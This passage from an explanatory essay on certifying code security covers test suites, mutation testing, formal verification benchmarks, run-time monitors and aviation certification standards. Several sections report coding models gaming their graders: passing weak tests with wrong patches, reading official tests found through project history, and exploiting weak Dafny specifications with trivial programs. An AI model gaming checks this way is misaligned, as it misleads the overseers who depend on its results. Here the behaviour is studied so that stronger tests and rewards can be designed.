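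*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to training data. It began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. For each task, a model wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them through the same grader that training would use. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. The model also tried correct patches that differed from the reference, and judged the tests too strict on 17.6% of tasks.

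The researchers then tried to strengthen the weak suites without changing the tasks. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the reference patch still had to pass. They succeeded for 4,909 of the 5,351 suites.

One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the original tests and another with the stronger tests, on the same 4,889 tasks. After 200 training steps, the stronger-test model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified. The original-test model's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. By step 250, the stronger-test model had fully solved only 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the original-test model, but some of the original-test model's apparent successes were probably false passes.

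This gain is much larger than the 0.2 points that Zhang found with stronger tests for short Python problems. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests had a known weakness, so stronger tests had more errors to correct. They also trained an agent on real projects. But neither experiment measured security, and most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons use one training run per condition, while Zhang repeated each condition five times.

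Mutants can also guide test writing. In SWE-ABS, showing wrong patches to a test-writing model exposed many more false passes than coverage did. For security, developers could start from a secure patch, delete or weaken each of its checks, and ask for a test that detects the change. When Wang and colleagues taught their model to write security tests, they similarly kept a generated test only if it ran and distinguished the secure version from the vulnerable one.

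Hiding the tests prevents an agent from copying the expected answers only if it can't find them elsewhere. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues found that an agent with access to the project's history and the internet cheated 19 times, and in 13 trials it read the official tests. When they blocked access to both, they found no cheating, and the share of tasks the agent solved fell from 65% to 50%.

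Hidden tests can still miss the same flaw on every attempt if they never change. Refreshing them, by drawing new tests for each attempt, gives them repeated chances to catch it. The earlier property-based test for `read_user_file` generates 2,800 names, and the half-right function fails on only one of them. A fixed suite of 100 randomly chosen names would probably omit that name and so accept the function every time. If the training software drew 100 new names for each attempt, it would reject the function about 3.6% of the time. In the simple model of training described earlier, this would raise the share of fully secure attempts from 30% to 94% in 100 rounds. Refreshing helps only if the generator can produce an input that exposes the flaw.

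Tasks that a model has already solved also need to be retested. Liu and colleagues stopped training on a task once the model had solved it on all eight attempts. When they later retested their 4-billion-parameter model on a sample of these retired tasks, its average reward had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.85 over 150 steps. The training reward hardly changed, because retired tasks were still counted as solved.

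### Flaws that every added check can miss

All these methods need someone to define what counts as a violation. This is easiest for general rules, such as "user input must not become a command", but many security rules are specific to one application. FALCON has a detector for programs that give protected data to the wrong person, but it works only if the task specifies who is unauthorised. Suppose a company's managers may read their own team's reviews but not those of other teams, and the task is only to build "a page that shows reviews". If the code shows every review to every manager, a probe can record this, but nothing in the task identifies it as forbidden.

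Random probes are also unlikely to find flaws with rare triggers. If a program grants access to anyone who sends one particular 32-bit number, ten random probes have about a one in 430 million chance of finding it. An attacker model that reads the code may notice the number, but the developer has no guarantee that it will. Training does not penalize the flaw until a check detects it.

FALCON's detectors could also miss timing leaks like the Django flaw from SusVibes, because they check for events such as a leaked marker or a dangerous command, and none compares response times. Probes that run one at a time, with nothing else changing the folder, will not normally expose the link-swapping attack on the repaired `read_user_file`.

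The held-out scores have the same blind spots, because they also come from finite test suites. When FALCON raises the CWEval score to 86.6%, the remaining 13.4% of programs have a known failure. The others passed the benchmark's tests, but some may contain a flaw that neither the benchmark nor FALCON tests for.

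## Can proofs and run-time limits certify what tests cannot?

Even a well-designed test suite leaves most inputs untried. Developers have two alternatives that don't depend on choosing the right inputs. They can prove that a program never violates a property, or run it under a limit that blocks the violation as the program attempts it.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification, with a computer checking the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes two families of tools. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a language model writes the proof, and the software checks every step. In a verification language such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust programs, the developer writes the specification next to the code, and an automatic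 solver does the routine logic. The solver often needs hints, such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.

A specification usually consists of preconditions, which must hold when a call begins, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. This sketch states the containment property of `read_user_file` in Dafny's notation, without the definitions of its helper terms:

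```dafny
method ReadUserFile(folder: Path, name: string) returns (text: string)
  requires IsFolder(folder)
  ensures forall p :: p in Opened() ==> Inside(RealPath(p), RealPath(folder))
```

`Opened()` is the set of paths that the call opens, and `RealPath` resolves double dots and links, so the last line requires every opened file to be inside the folder.

The proof for the repaired function has two cases. If the containment check fails, the function raises an error before it opens anything, so the postcondition holds. If the check succeeds, the path lies inside the folder, and the function opens only that path. Neither case depends on a particular name, so the proof covers every possible name. The verifier would fail to prove the postcondition for the insecure version. It would also fail for the half-right version, because a name without double dots can still begin with a slash.

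### What the proof leaves out

The second case assumes that the path still leads to the same file when the function opens it. Suppose Alice wants the other user's key and can create links in her own folder:

1. Alice requests `notes.txt`, an ordinary file.
2. The function resolves the path to `/data/alice/notes.txt`, and the check succeeds.
3. Alice replaces `notes.txt` with a link to `/data/other/key`.
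4. The function opens the path, follows the link and returns the key.

The check establishes that the path leads inside the folder when the check runs, but the postcondition concerns where the path leads when the file is opened. If the verifier's model of the file system has no other users, the path leads to the same place both times and the proof succeeds. If the model allowed links to change, the proof would fail, and the developer would have to combine the check and the opening into one operation. Linux offers such an operation, `openat2`, which can refuse any path that leaves a given folder.

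Errors can also occur in the software around the verified code. *lean-zip* is a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested the library with nearly 106 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the archive reader, which had no proofs, with a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

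Even the proof checker can be wrong. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts how Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the program that checks proofs. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour after that report. Anyone can prove any statement from a contradiction, including that the insecure `read_user_file` satisfies containment. Such bugs are rare because the kernel is small, and people can recheck old proofs after a repair.

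### How well models write verified code

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

Language models have quickly changed this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write both code and proof from a formal specification. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

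*VERINA* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In 2025, the best proof success rate with a single attempt was 4.9%. Later that year, a system from Harmonic proved 160 of the statements and refuted 23 others, proving that those programs did not meet their specifications. By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, had settled all 189 by proof or refutation. They used Claude Fable 5 without extra training, in a system where an agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents. The hardest proofs took more than 300 of these other agents.

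Ganguly and colleagues then built harder tasks from ordinary Rust programs, which a tool translated into Lean. Proofs about such programs must deal with details that textbook versions leave out, such as numbers that overflow and list positions that don't exist. Given 30 minutes for each statement, the same system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. These proofs are about the Lean translation. The researchers checked that it behaves like the Rust original by running both on the same test inputs, so applying the proofs to the Rust program still depends on tests.

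Whole projects are harder to verify than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated 43 software projects into Lean and asked agents to write every function and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed.

| Benchmark | Date of result | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
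| Vericoding, Dafny | 2025 | Code and proof for one specification | 82% |
| Vericoding, Verus | 2025 | Code and proof for one specification | 44% |
| Vericoding, Lean | 2025 | Code and proof for one specification | 27% |
| VERINA, Lean | 2025 | Proof | 4.9% |
| VERINA, Lean | October 2026 | Proof or refutation | 100% |
| Translated Rust, Lean | October 2026 | Proof about existing code | 52.7% |
| Vero, Lean | August 2026 | Code and all proofs for a whole project | 27 of 43 |

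### When the proof checker gives the reward

A proof checker can replace the test suite as the source of reward. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems in Dafny, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.02 to 0.58. But when Tan read some of the successful programs, several had not solved the problem. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative:

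```dafny
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which satisfies the specification for every input. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan calls this "specification hacking". After filtering out weak, leaky and trivial specifications, Tan kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks. Training on these, with the verifier's errors shown between attempts, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

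The problem is worse when the model writes the specification too. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for specifications that the verifier could prove about existing code, and the model learned to write weak ones that were trivially true. The weakest possible postcondition is `ensures true`, and the precondition `requires false` is just as empty because no call meets it, so none can violate the postcondition. *SpecRL* (2026) gives both a reward of zero. That removes the obvious cases, but `result >= 0` would pass such a filter because it has the form of a real requirement.

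Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward that discourages the model from changing the specification or assuming what it should prove. It also gives partial credit for the share of proof obligations, the separate logical claims the verifier has to establish, that a program meets:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
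| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out Dafny tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised it to only 71.0%, since that reward gives no signal when every attempt at a task fails. In each case, Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, so all the trained scores are probably somewhat too high.

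Their safeguards protect the specification that the task supplies, whatever its quality. They would accept `result := 0` for Cowbell Packing and could even favour insecure code. Suppose the specification for `read_user_file` says only that the function returns the text of any existing file that the folder and name lead to. The insecure version satisfies this for every non-empty name, while the repaired version violates it by refusing `../other/key`.

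Ma and colleagues also had the model repair real Python projects by writing a patch and a small verified program that captured the required behaviour. After training, the share of patches that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the reward in this experiment included those tests, and the patches showed no clear improvement without a second model to help with proofs. The verifier checked only the small program. Before this training, 76.1% of attempts had a complete proof and 59.6% had a passing patch, so at least 16.5% had a complete proof but a failing patch.

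### Is the specification or the proof harder?

As proofs become easier to produce, many specialists expect specifications to hold verification back. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has already moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Models can draft specifications, but they make the same kind of error as when they write test oracles. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a plain-language requirement along with code that might be wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were weak or reproduced the code's mistake, and better prompts did not fully prevent this.

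The results from Vero suggest the opposite. Agents failed to finish 16 of its 43 projects, even though people had already written and reviewed the specifications. Ye and colleagues found that the statements left unproved tended to depend on a few shared facts about the whole project that the agent never discovered. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models were less likely to prove statements that depended on many other parts of a project.

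More computing power may overcome much of this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Although all of them came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software, the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

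Whether a property is harder to state or to prove depends on the property. "Never read memory outside the permitted range" means nearly the same thing for every program, so experts can write it once and spend their effort on proofs. "Managers may read only their own team's reviews" applies to one company, and somebody there has to state it. The rule for `read_user_file` is in between, since path traversal is a general weakness but only the service's owner knows whether Alice's team has a shared folder.

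For certification, a specification error is also more dangerous than a missing proof. The checker reports a missing proof, but it reports no error when a specification omits a rule, and the resulting proof looks as convincing as any other. In Vero, some faulty specifications survived manual review and were discovered only when agents proved that no program could satisfy them. This method can't find specifications that require too little, because any secure program satisfies those.

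### Stopping a violation while the program runs

A monitor checks each relevant action and blocks any that would break a rule, without needing a proof about the program. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, this works only if the monitor gains control at every relevant event, can stop the program, and is safe from tampering.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. When it stops a run after *i* states, it has no information about what would have come next, so it must also stop every other run that begins with the same *i* states. Every run it forbids therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

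Containment is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. Each time `read_user_file` tries to open a file, the monitor allows it only if the file lies inside the user's folder. This protects even the insecure version against file names that no tester thought of. But the monitor has to check the file that the system actually opens. If it checks the path before the program opens the file, Alice can swap the link between the two steps, as before.

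A monitor can't enforce some safety properties because it can't prevent the bad event. For example, if the property is that nobody waits longer than thirty seconds for a reply, a monitor can detect that thirty seconds have passed, but stopping the program won't deliver the reply.

A monitor also can't recognise an information leak like the one in `reply`, but for a different reason. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and a monitor observes only one run. It could prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking any reply after the program has read a secret. But a login page could not work under that rule, because its answer has to depend on the stored password.

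Blocking also reduces availability. When a file service refuses a request, the user just sees an error message, but when a monitor halts the software that controls an aircraft, the result may be worse than the violation it prevented.

### What languages and sandboxes rule out

Programming languages and operating systems already enforce some properties, whatever a program's tests show. Each limit covers certain events and comes with a cost:

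| Limit | What it rules out | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Access outside a program's own data, use of memory it has released | Wrong permissions, errors in the runtime or in code marked unsafe | Run-time checks, memory management, rewriting of old C code |
| Separate type for checked paths | Opening a path that skipped the check | An error in the check itself | Changes to all code that handles paths |
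| Information-flow types | A secret value affecting a public output | Leaks the types don't track, such as timing | Rejection of some harmless programs |
| Sandbox | Use of files or networks outside its permissions | Misuse of whatever it permits | Setup, some speed, features that break when permissions are too narrow |

In safe Rust, trying to read past the end of a list stops the program, so code like that behind Heartbleed would crash instead of sending out neighbouring memory. An attacker could still use the crash to take the service offline. Memory safety does not prevent path traversal, since the insecure `read_user_file` is written in Python, which is memory-safe.

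A type system can help catch the missing check. Suppose only one function can create values of a type called `ContainedPath`, and that function performs the containment check. If every function that opens files accepts only a `ContainedPath`, the compiler rejects any code that omits the check. Reviewers can then examine one function instead of every place where the program opens a file. An agent could still get around the check by editing the type or calling the operating system directly, so the project has to forbid both.

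Information-flow types work where a monitor fails because the compiler examines all the code, including branches that a given run doesn't take. The compiler would reject `reply` because the secret decides which branch runs, and it would also reject a version in which both branches return the same number, although that version leaks nothing through its output.

A sandbox is often the easiest limit to add to code that an agent has already written. The service could run each of Alice's requests in a process that has access only to `/data/alice`. The insecure function would then fail to open `/data/other/key`, even if someone swapped links, because the process has no access to that file. The sandbox would also block Alice's link to her team's shared folder until someone added that folder to the permissions. If one process served all users, it would need access to every folder, and the sandbox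 would no longer block the traversal.

### What certification schemes require

Industries that certify software combine tests with other evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, assigns each component a level according to how serious its failure would be. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, and Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71. Many Level A objectives require checking by someone other than the author.

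Under DO-178C, tests must come from written requirements and include abnormal inputs. Developers then measure coverage to find code the tests missed, using modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. If some code never ran, they must explain why, and the cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Passing tests are necessary, but they are weak evidence without the requirements behind them. The standard also states that reaching a level, even Level A, does not imply any failure rate for the software.

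Its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They still have to test on the real hardware, because a proof about a model of the machine can't show that the machine matches the model. The link-swapping problem is a small example of such a mismatch.

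DO-178C covers failures and leaves deliberate attacks to other aviation standards. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, covers such attacks. The developer writes a security target, a document stating what the product protects, against which threats, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then examines the product at one of seven assurance levels.

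The laboratory repeats some of the developer's tests and adds its own. It also searches for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. The product has to resist an attacker with basic skills and resources at the lowest levels, and an attacker with high skills and resources at the top two. A product can pass all its functional tests and still fail because an evaluator found a way in. For `read_user_file`, an experienced evaluator would probably try `../other/key` in the first few minutes, whether or not the developer's tests included it.

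The seventh and highest level also requires the developer to formally describe the product's security functions and its high-level design, and to prove that the two agree. The scheme does not require a proof about the code itself. If the design includes a containment check and a programmer leaves it out of the code, the proof remains valid, and the evaluators have to find the omission by reading the code, testing it or attacking it.
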